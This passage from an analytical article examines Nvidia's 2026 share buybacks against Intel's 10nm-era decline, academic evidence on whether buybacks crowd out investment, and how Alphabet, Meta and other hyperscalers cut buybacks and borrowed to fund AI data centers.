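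The Trump administration is considering a stake in Nvidia too, but it has disclosed no size, price or timeline, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Weighs U.S. Government Stake in Nvidia After Intel Deal* (2026). Issuing new shares to the government, as Intel did, would offset part of Nvidia's buyback. A 10% stake would cost about $480 billion at $200 a share, so a stake as large as the one in Intel seems unlikely.

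### Did the buybacks cause Intel's decline?

Intel's decline began with a technical gamble. Chipmakers print circuits with light, and by the mid-2010s the light they used, with a wavelength of 193 nanometers, was too coarse for the smallest features. Extreme ultraviolet light, which would replace it, was not ready. Intel decided to make its next generation of chips, called 10nm, with the old light. It planned three changes at once: printing the finest layers in four or more steps, using cobalt for some of the wiring, and rearranging the transistors. The strategy scholar Rumelt explains in *Intel's Fall From Grace* that the aim was to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area.

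Intel had planned 10nm for 2016 or 2017, but its yield, the proportion of chips on each wafer that work, was too low. The problem took three years to fix, according to SemiAnalysis' *Intel on the Brink of Death*. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes chips that other companies design, took a less ambitious step and was producing a competing generation in volume in 2018. Intel's next generation was also late, mainly because of yield problems, according to its *Form 10-K* for 2020. Rumelt attributes part of that delay to Intel's reliance on its own design tools, because the new light required closer work with outside suppliers. By 2021 Intel was two generations behind, according to Fortune (2024).

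The timing makes it unlikely that a shortage of cash caused the 10nm failure. Intel spent only $9.2 billion on buybacks from 2015 through 2017, and the large increase came in 2018, when the process was already late. Intel earned about $21 billion a year from 2018 through 2020. Rumelt calls the buyback explanation "basically wrongheaded". Even Lazonick and Hopkins concede that buybacks had not limited Intel's spending on manufacturing.

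They argue that stock-based pay rewarded Intel's executives for raising the share price, and that the executives increasingly lacked the ability to direct difficult engineering. Swan had spent his career in finance, and yearly buybacks were almost three times as high under him as under his predecessor. Rumelt's account partly supports their argument. Intel's strict profit requirements for new products discouraged it from entering less profitable markets, and it turned down Apple's request to make the iPhone's processor.

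But Intel had the same incentives when it was winning. Andy Grove, who ran the company during its rise in the 1990s, received 90% of his $170 million in pay from stock. Intel spent $69 billion on buybacks through 2009, when it was usually about 18 months ahead of its competitors. Brian Krzanich, the chief executive during the 10nm failure, was a former manufacturing engineer. Stock pay may have made Intel's problems worse, but it can't by itself explain why they began when they did.

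The better-supported criticism is that buybacks left Intel with less money for its recovery. Another $40 billion would not have made the 10nm process work in 2018, but from 2022 it could have paid for factories while sales fell. Intel might then not have needed to sell so many shares when the price was near its low.

### Do buybacks drain investment in general?

*Profits Without Prosperity* (Lazonick, 2014) made the best-known case against buybacks. Lazonick studied 449 companies that were in the S&P 500 and publicly listed from 2003 through 2012. They spent 54% of their net income, or $2.4 trillion, on buybacks and another 37% on dividends, which he said left very little for investment or higher wages.

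Companies can invest more than the remaining 9%, because they subtract most research spending and all wages before they calculate net income. They also subtract depreciation, the yearly loss in value of buildings and machines, though it uses no cash that year. Intel distributed 102% of its net income from 2011 through 2015 and still spent $103 billion on research, plant and equipment. Lazonick and Hopkins count $87 billion of depreciation, $45 billion of long-term borrowing and $12 billion from stock sales, mainly to employees, among Intel's other sources of cash over the whole decade.

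Fried and Wang add in *Are Buybacks Really Shortchanging Investment?* (2018) that companies also issue shares, which offsets part of their buybacks. S&P 500 companies paid out $7 trillion from 2007 through 2016, over 96% of their net income. In *Short-Termism and Capital Flows* (2018), Fried and Wang report that net payouts were only 41% of net income after subtracting share issues and including all public companies. Investment rose substantially over the decade.

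Nvidia's buybacks and dividends came to 34% of its $120 billion profit in fiscal 2026. Subtracting the roughly $14 billion of new shares that employees kept after tax withholding from those payouts lowers the figure to 22%.

Fried and Wang's reply is a good answer to the claim that American companies as a whole are running out of money to invest, but it doesn't show that any particular company invests enough. Intel's shareholders could invest the cash they received in younger companies. That may be good for the economy, but it did nothing to restore Intel's ability to make advanced chips. Lazonick and Hopkins, who care about that ability in particular, wanted the government to ban US chip companies from open-market buybacks in return for $50 billion of aid.

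### Companies about to miss a forecast

Simply comparing companies that buy back shares with companies that don't is misleading, because a company may buy back shares when it has few good projects. Its low investment would then be a cause of the buyback. Almeida, Fos and Kronlund avoided this problem in *The real effects of share repurchases* (2016) by using analysts' forecasts of earnings per share.

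Suppose two pump makers each have 10 million shares, and analysts expect both to earn $1.00 a share. The first is going to earn $10.02 million and beat the forecast, while the second is going to earn $9.92 million, or 99.2 cents a share, and miss it. The second company can reach $1.00 by retiring 80,000 shares early enough in the year, which costs $1.6 million at $20 a share. The two companies are otherwise almost the same, so a later difference in their investment probably comes from the buyback.

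Almeida and colleagues found that companies just below the forecast were much more likely to make buybacks that raised earnings per share. This kind of comparison around a threshold is called a regression discontinuity design. Only some companies below the threshold respond with a buyback, so researchers estimate its effect as

effect of a buyback = jump in investment at the threshold / jump in the probability of a buyback

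Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 20% of companies just below the forecast buy back shares, compared with 10% of those just above it, and that the companies just below invest 1% less. Dividing 1% by the difference in buyback rates, 0.10, gives an estimated 10% cut in investment at the companies that bought shares because of the forecast.

These buybacks came with lower employment, investment and cash holdings. Companies cut capital spending, jobs and research within the next four quarters, according to Mante (2016), in *The Real Effects of Share Repurchases (Digest Summary)*. Almeida, Ersahin and colleagues later used US Census data in *Do Short-Term Incentives Affect Long-Term Productivity?* and found that companies made cuts at factories regardless of how productive they were, which makes it harder to argue that managers were only removing waste.

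The design depends on companies landing on one side of the threshold more or less by chance. A manager who also cuts research to reach the forecast would weaken that assumption. The result applies only to buybacks that companies make to reach a forecast, and many buybacks have other purposes.

It applies poorly to Nvidia, which is too large and profitable for this tactic to be useful. Nvidia earned $2.70 a share in the October quarter. To add one cent, it would have had to spend around $20 billion to retire about 89 million shares on the first day. It did spend about that much, but over the whole quarter, so the purchases added only about half a cent. By comparison, revenue exceeded Nvidia's own forecast by $7.8 billion, which added about 20 cents a share.

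### What happened when countries legalized buybacks

Many countries once banned or severely restricted buybacks and lifted those limits in different years, so researchers can compare companies before and after each change with companies in countries where the law stayed the same.

Two studies of these changes reach opposite conclusions about investment. Wang, Yin and Yu (2021), in *Real effects of share repurchases legalization on corporate behaviors*, used changes from 1985 to 2010 and found that companies paid for buybacks mainly with their own cash and cut capital spending and research. Share prices rose at first, but profitability, growth and innovation were lower in the long run. Tobin and Wang, in *Does Share Repurchase Legalization Really Harm Corporate Investments?*, found that legalization increased investment. The increases were at least twice as large in countries where companies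 had more trouble raising capital or held more cash.

Both studies could be right if the companies that bought back shares invested less and the cash went to other companies that invested more. Wang and colleagues' results concern companies that made buybacks, and those companies may already have had weaker prospects, while Tobin and Wang's results concern the wider effect of the law. Differences in samples and statistical methods could also explain the disagreement. Neither study shows whether a company like Nvidia will invest less.

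### Nvidia compared with Intel in 2020

*NVIDIA's $150-Billion Protection Payoff*, from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, applies the critics' argument to Nvidia and describes a system that starves productive investment. The next table compares Nvidia with Intel in the last full year before Intel stopped its buybacks.

| | Intel, 2020 | Nvidia, first half of fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Research as part of revenue | 17.4% | 7.5% |
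| Capital spending as part of revenue | 18% | 2.5% |
| Buybacks as part of free cash flow | 67% | 56% |
| Buybacks compared with research and capital spending | 0.5 times | 2.2 times |

Nvidia looks worse than Intel on three of the four measures, but mostly because its revenue is so large and it owns few factories. It spent about as much on research in six months as Intel did in all of 2020. Intel's research budget also had to cover new manufacturing processes, which TSMC develops for Nvidia. Nvidia's research spending has kept pace with its buybacks so far.

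Nvidia and Intel are most alike in the share of free cash flow they spend on buybacks. If Nvidia meets its sales forecast and its timetable, it will spend about 70% of its free cash flow on buybacks through January 2028. That is a slightly larger share than Intel spent in 2020, when it was also reporting record revenue.

Intel and Nvidia differ most in who pays for their factories. Intel had to rebuild its manufacturing with its own money just as its profits fell. TSMC, which makes chips for Nvidia, spent $17.2 billion on plant and equipment in 2020 and planned $30 billion for 2021, and it recovers such costs from many customers. If Nvidia's chips fell behind, it would need better designs, which cost far less than new factories. But in a slump, Nvidia's supply commitments and guarantees could leave it short of cash, much as factory spending left Intel.

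## Buybacks at Alphabet and other large customers of Nvidia

Nvidia's buybacks rose by about two-thirds in the first nine months of fiscal 2027, while some of its largest customers sharply cut theirs. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together spent $13.6 billion on buybacks from January through September 2026. That was 83% less than the $81.8 billion they spent a year earlier, according to a Reuters analysis summarized in Eastmoney's *回购金额骤降83%* (2026) ("Buybacks plunge 83%").

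Nearly all of the drop came from Alphabet and Meta, which spent $66.5 billion on buybacks in the first nine months of 2025 and nothing in the same months of 2026. The table shows how much cash each company had in its last full year before the cuts.

| Company | Buybacks, 2025 | Capital spending, 2025 | Free cash flow, 2025 | Buybacks, January–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $45 billion | $91 billion | $73 billion | none |
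| Meta | $26 billion | $72 billion | $44 billion | none |
| Microsoft (year to June 2025) | $18 billion | $65 billion | $72 billion | about $13 billion |
| Amazon | none | $128 billion | $11 billion | none |
| Oracle (year to May 2025) | $0.6 billion | $21 billion | −$0.4 billion | very little |

Microsoft still buys back shares every quarter, but its spending fell to $4.4 billion in the September quarter from $5.7 billion a year earlier. Its $3.4 billion in the first quarter was the lowest total for the four largest AI spenders in nearly a decade, according to Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Stock Buybacks Vanish as AI Spending Spree Eats Up Cash* (2026).

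Amazon has never bought back much stock. It spent $6 billion on buybacks in 2022, its first in ten years, and has made none since. Oracle was once one of the heaviest buyers of its own stock, spending about $92 billion in fiscal 2019 through 2022. It cut back sharply before the AI boom began, after borrowing to buy the health-records company Cerner.

Alphabet's example is a warning that Nvidia may not use its full authorization. Alphabet's board approved $70 billion of buybacks in April 2025. The company bought back $40 billion of shares in the first nine months of that year and about $5 billion in the fourth quarter, then stopped. Even if all of those purchases had come out of the April approval, about $25 billion would have been left.

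### How the customers paid for their data centers

*微软等五大科技巨头因AI开支大砍八成回购* ("Five tech giants cut buybacks by 80% because of AI spending"; Li, 2026) reports the five companies' combined cash flows for 2026. The 2025 figures below for operating cash and capital spending are calculated from the article's growth rate and free cash flow. Figures may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| January–September | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
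|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | $421 billion | $543 billion | +$122 billion |
| Capital spending | $277 billion | $557 billion | +$280 billion |
| Free cash flow | $144 billion | −$14 billion | −$158 billion |
| Dividends | $34 billion | $37 billion | +$3 billion |
| Buybacks | $82 billion | $14 billion | −$68 billion |
| Left after dividends and buybacks | $28 billion | −$65 billion | −$92 billion |

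The companies' capital spending doubled and exceeded their operating cash for the first time in data going back to 2011. Growth in operating cash covered 44% of the increase in capital spending, and the cut in buybacks covered another 24%. The companies covered the remaining third by borrowing, selling shares and saving less. They cut buybacks rather than dividends, as companies usually do.

Borrowing by Nvidia's large customers had already increased in the autumn of 2025, when Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds, Meta $30 billion, Alphabet $17.5 billion in the US and Amazon $15 billion. Oracle then planned to raise $45 billion to $50 billion in 2026 from debt and new shares. Amazon's capital spending in the September quarter of 2026 was $75.9 billion, almost 80% more than its operating cash flow, and it issued $48.1 billion of long-term debt.

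*Alphabet postQ* (Kataria, 2026) reports that Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative in the June quarter. The company has since raised about $12.4 billion by selling shares and $29.0 billion by selling bonds. A year earlier, it was one of the companies buying back the most stock.

In Magzter's *BIG TECH REINING IN STAKE BUYBACKS TO FUND AI RACE*, Robert Schiffman, a credit analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, attributed the lower buybacks to a question of "what are the best uses of capital" rather than a shortage of money. That was a fair description in early 2026, when most of the companies still had positive free cash flow. It fits less well now that they are borrowing to pay for data centers, though lenders are still willing to finance them.

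Shareholders also lose a boost to earnings per share. The bank ING calculates that buybacks reduced Alphabet's share count by 9.5% between the end of 2020 and 2025, which added about 2% a year to earnings per share. That boost has ended just as depreciation on new data centers starts to rise. If a company buys $100 billion of servers and expects them to last six years, its free cash flow falls by $100 billion at once, but its profit falls by only about $17 billion a year. Mark Schilsky of JPMorgan says investors focus far more on earnings per share than on free cash flow, so they may be slow to react to the full cost.

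Alphabet's shares fell by more than 12% on October 29 in reaction to its results, erasing about $500 billion of market value, according to International Business Times' *Stocks Break Winning Streak Dragged by Alphabet's Worst Ever Post-Earnings Performance* (2026). The loss was 11 times what Alphabet spent on buybacks in 2025.

### Buybacks in the rest of the US market

Other companies more than made up for the cuts. S&P 500 companies bought back a record $825.4 billion of shares in the first three quarters of 2026, 15% more than a year earlier, according to Birinyi Associates data in JRJ's *AI投资热潮未阻美股回购步伐* (2026) ("The AI investment boom has not slowed US buybacks"). Banks and energy companies increased their buybacks. Without the five Nvidia customers, the total rose roughly 28%, though this estimate combines figures from two data providers.

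Birinyi's totals are not directly comparable with older ones from S&P Dow Jones Indices (2025), which put S&P 500 buybacks at a record $293.5 billion in the first quarter of 2025, $234.6 billion in the second and $249.0 billion in the third. Buybacks for the 12 months to September 2025 reached a record $1.020 trillion. The first three quarters of 2025 add up to $777 billion, while Birinyi's growth rate implies about $718 billion for the same period. Comparing Birinyi's 2026 total with S&P's $777 billion for 2025 would therefore show growth of only 6%.

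The national record, like Nvidia's authorization, looks smaller when measured against market value. By June, S&P 500 buybacks had fallen to their smallest percentage of market value since late 2023, according to Bank of America research cited by Advisor Perspectives (2026). The bank expects net buybacks to add half a percentage point to S&P 500 earnings per share in 2027, about half the usual contribution.

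S&P 500 companies had announced $1.59 trillion in buybacks by November 30, up 22% from a year earlier. Nvidia's two approvals in 2026 came to $230 billion, compared with $60 billion in 2025, which accounts for almost 60% of the increase. Excluding Nvidia, announced buybacks grew by about 9%.

This makes it harder to interpret the 50% fall in buybacks from July through September 23 that Reuters mentioned in its story on Nvidia's announcement. The version KSL published omits the data provider, the comparison period, and whether the figure counts announcements or purchases. LSEG supplied other market data in the story and may have supplied this figure too.

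Purchases almost certainly didn't halve. S&P 500 companies' purchases rose by 15% in the first half of 2026, according to Goldman Sachs data in Wallstreetcn's *企业回购重启* (2026) ("Corporate buybacks restart"). Birinyi found the same growth over nine months, which would be impossible if third-quarter purchases had halved from a year earlier.

A fall in announcements is more plausible, partly because the summer of 2025 was exceptionally busy. Companies announced an average of $7.2 billion of buybacks a day in the first six weeks of that earnings season, according to EPFR's *More record-breaking stock buybacks in the US* (2025). No earlier July–August season had exceeded $6 billion a day. A comparison of the two summers would include Nvidia's $60 billion approval of August 2025 but not its $150 billion increase, which came five days after the 2026 count ended.

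The fall may also be partly seasonal. Scheid and Sabater (2025) found that the value of buyback transactions worldwide dropped sharply from June to July 2025 and stayed lower through September. Their database recorded only $329 billion of transactions for the year to September 22, less than half of what S&P Dow Jones Indices counted for the S&P 500 alone. Databases like this clearly miss many purchases, so a sharp fall in one of them doesn't necessarily mean companies were buying much less.

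### From customers' cash to Nvidia's shareholders

Some of the money that hyperscalers no longer spend on their own buybacks funds Nvidia's, but most of it goes elsewhere.

The estimate below starts with the five companies' capital spending from January through September. Hyperscalers buy about half of Nvidia's data center products, or roughly $136 billion worth in the first nine months of fiscal 2027. Nvidia kept about 55 cents of each dollar of revenue as operating profit after tax and paid 25 cents of each dollar to shareholders through buybacks and dividends. The last column applies the same proportions to the $68.2 billion the customers cut from their buybacks.

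| Step | Total | Per dollar of capital spending | If $68.2 billion followed the same path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' capital spending | $557 billion | $1.00 | $68.2 billion |
| Nvidia's sales to them | $136 billion | $0.24 | $16.7 billion |
| Nvidia's operating profit after tax | $75 billion | $0.13 | $9.2 billion |
| Buybacks and dividends at Nvidia | $34 billion | $0.06 | $4.2 billion |

On this estimate, about 6% of the money saved on buybacks reached Nvidia's shareholders. Nvidia kept some of the rest, and the remainder paid for buildings, power equipment, memory, other companies' chips, and Nvidia's own costs and taxes. If the customers had instead spent the whole $68.2 billion on Nvidia's products, its shareholders would have received about $17 billion.

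The accounts can't show which estimate is closer, because money isn't earmarked. Alphabet could say that it used its operating cash for chips and borrowed for buildings, or the reverse, and its cash flow statement would be the same. The answer depends on what the companies would have done if they had kept buying back shares. If they had borrowed another $68 billion, Nvidia's sales might not have changed. If they had instead cut all capital spending by the same proportion, Nvidia would have lost about $17 billion of sales, or 6% of its revenue.

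The sales estimate also has gaps. The companies Nvidia counts as hyperscalers may not be these five, and its fiscal quarters end about a month later than most of theirs. Nvidia often sells to manufacturers that build servers for cloud companies, so the direct buyer is not always the final customer. Microsoft and Meta also rent Nvidia chips from smaller cloud companies, and those payments may not appear in their capital spending. Nvidia also invests in customers, so some cash flows from it to them.

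Nvidia's buybacks grew by about $24 billion in nine months, while the five customers' buybacks fell by $68 billion. An investor who owns the whole market holds all six companies, and so far has received less cash from their buybacks overall. MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, put the July shareholder yield (roughly, cash returned as a percentage of market value) at 0.28% for technology and communication companies and 1.99% for the rest of the US market.

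### Who profits and who carries the risk

On a pessimistic reading, suppliers such as Nvidia collect the boom's profits while customers carry the risk. Nvidia is usually paid within a few months, while its customers have to earn the money back over several years. If demand for AI services disappoints, Nvidia keeps the money from past sales, although it would lose future sales and might have to pay out on its guarantees. Ehren Stanhope of Franklin Templeton told Reuters that after 15 years of returning more and more cash to investors, companies may increasingly ask them for capital instead.

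This reading implies that Nvidia's buybacks will last only as long as its customers can raise money. They have almost no buybacks left to cut, since the remaining $13.6 billion equals only 2.4% of their capital spending. Suppose that their spending grows by 75% in a year, the rate Kress forecasts for Nvidia's revenue, and their operating cash grows by 29% again. Starting from the yearly rates of January through September 2026:

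Capital spending: 743 × 1.75 = $1,300 billion

Operating cash: 724 × 1.29 = $934 billion

After dividends, the companies would need about $415 billion from borrowing, share sales or savings, almost five times the 2026 rate. Lenders might provide that for a year or two, because it is less than half of the companies' yearly operating cash flow. Lenders are unlikely to keep funding a gap that grows that fast.

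The other reading is that the customers are investing early in assets that will produce returns later. Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla (2026) found in *Amazon postQ* that Amazon's cloud business grew in the June quarter at its fastest pace in more than four years, and Kataria describes surging demand for Alphabet's cloud services. Amazon said it expected a "strong long-term return on invested capital" when it announced plans to spend about $200 billion in 2026, later raised to about $220 billion. Amazon's profit is weaker evidence for this reading, because the June quarter included $53.4 billion of non-operating income, mainly from its investments.

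A simple calculation shows how much the new data centers would have to earn. If a company spends K on equipment that lasts n years and wants a yearly return of r, it needs yearly cash of

K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

The $557 billion that the five companies spent in nine months would have to bring in about $120 billion a year for six years to earn an 8% return. The true requirement is somewhat lower, because some of the money went to buildings, which last much longer.

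The companies' operating cash was rising at a yearly rate of about $163 billion, but much of it comes from advertising, shopping and ordinary software. US tax law also lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately, so capital spending temporarily raises operating cash by reducing taxes. Another year of capital spending at the same rate would require roughly another $160 billion of yearly cash.

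The evidence about demand so far supports the second reading, because customers are buying cloud services as fast as the companies can add capacity. But the first reading is right that lenders and shareholders have paid for the data centers before anyone knows how much the facilities will earn over their lifetimes.

If its customers' investments pay off, Nvidia could keep buying back shares long after January 2028, but it might still miss its current timetable. If the customers' capital spending grew only as fast as their operating cash, at 29% a year, and Nvidia's revenue grew at the same rate, that would be well short of the roughly 60% growth Nvidia needs in fiscal 2028 to pay for the whole plan from that period's cash flow. Sales to other customers would have to grow much faster to make up the difference.

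If Alphabet or Meta resumed buybacks, it would be an ambiguous sign for Nvidia. The companies might have begun to earn more cash from their data centers than they could use, or they might have decided to build fewer data centers, which would reduce the sales that pay for Nvidia's own buybacks.
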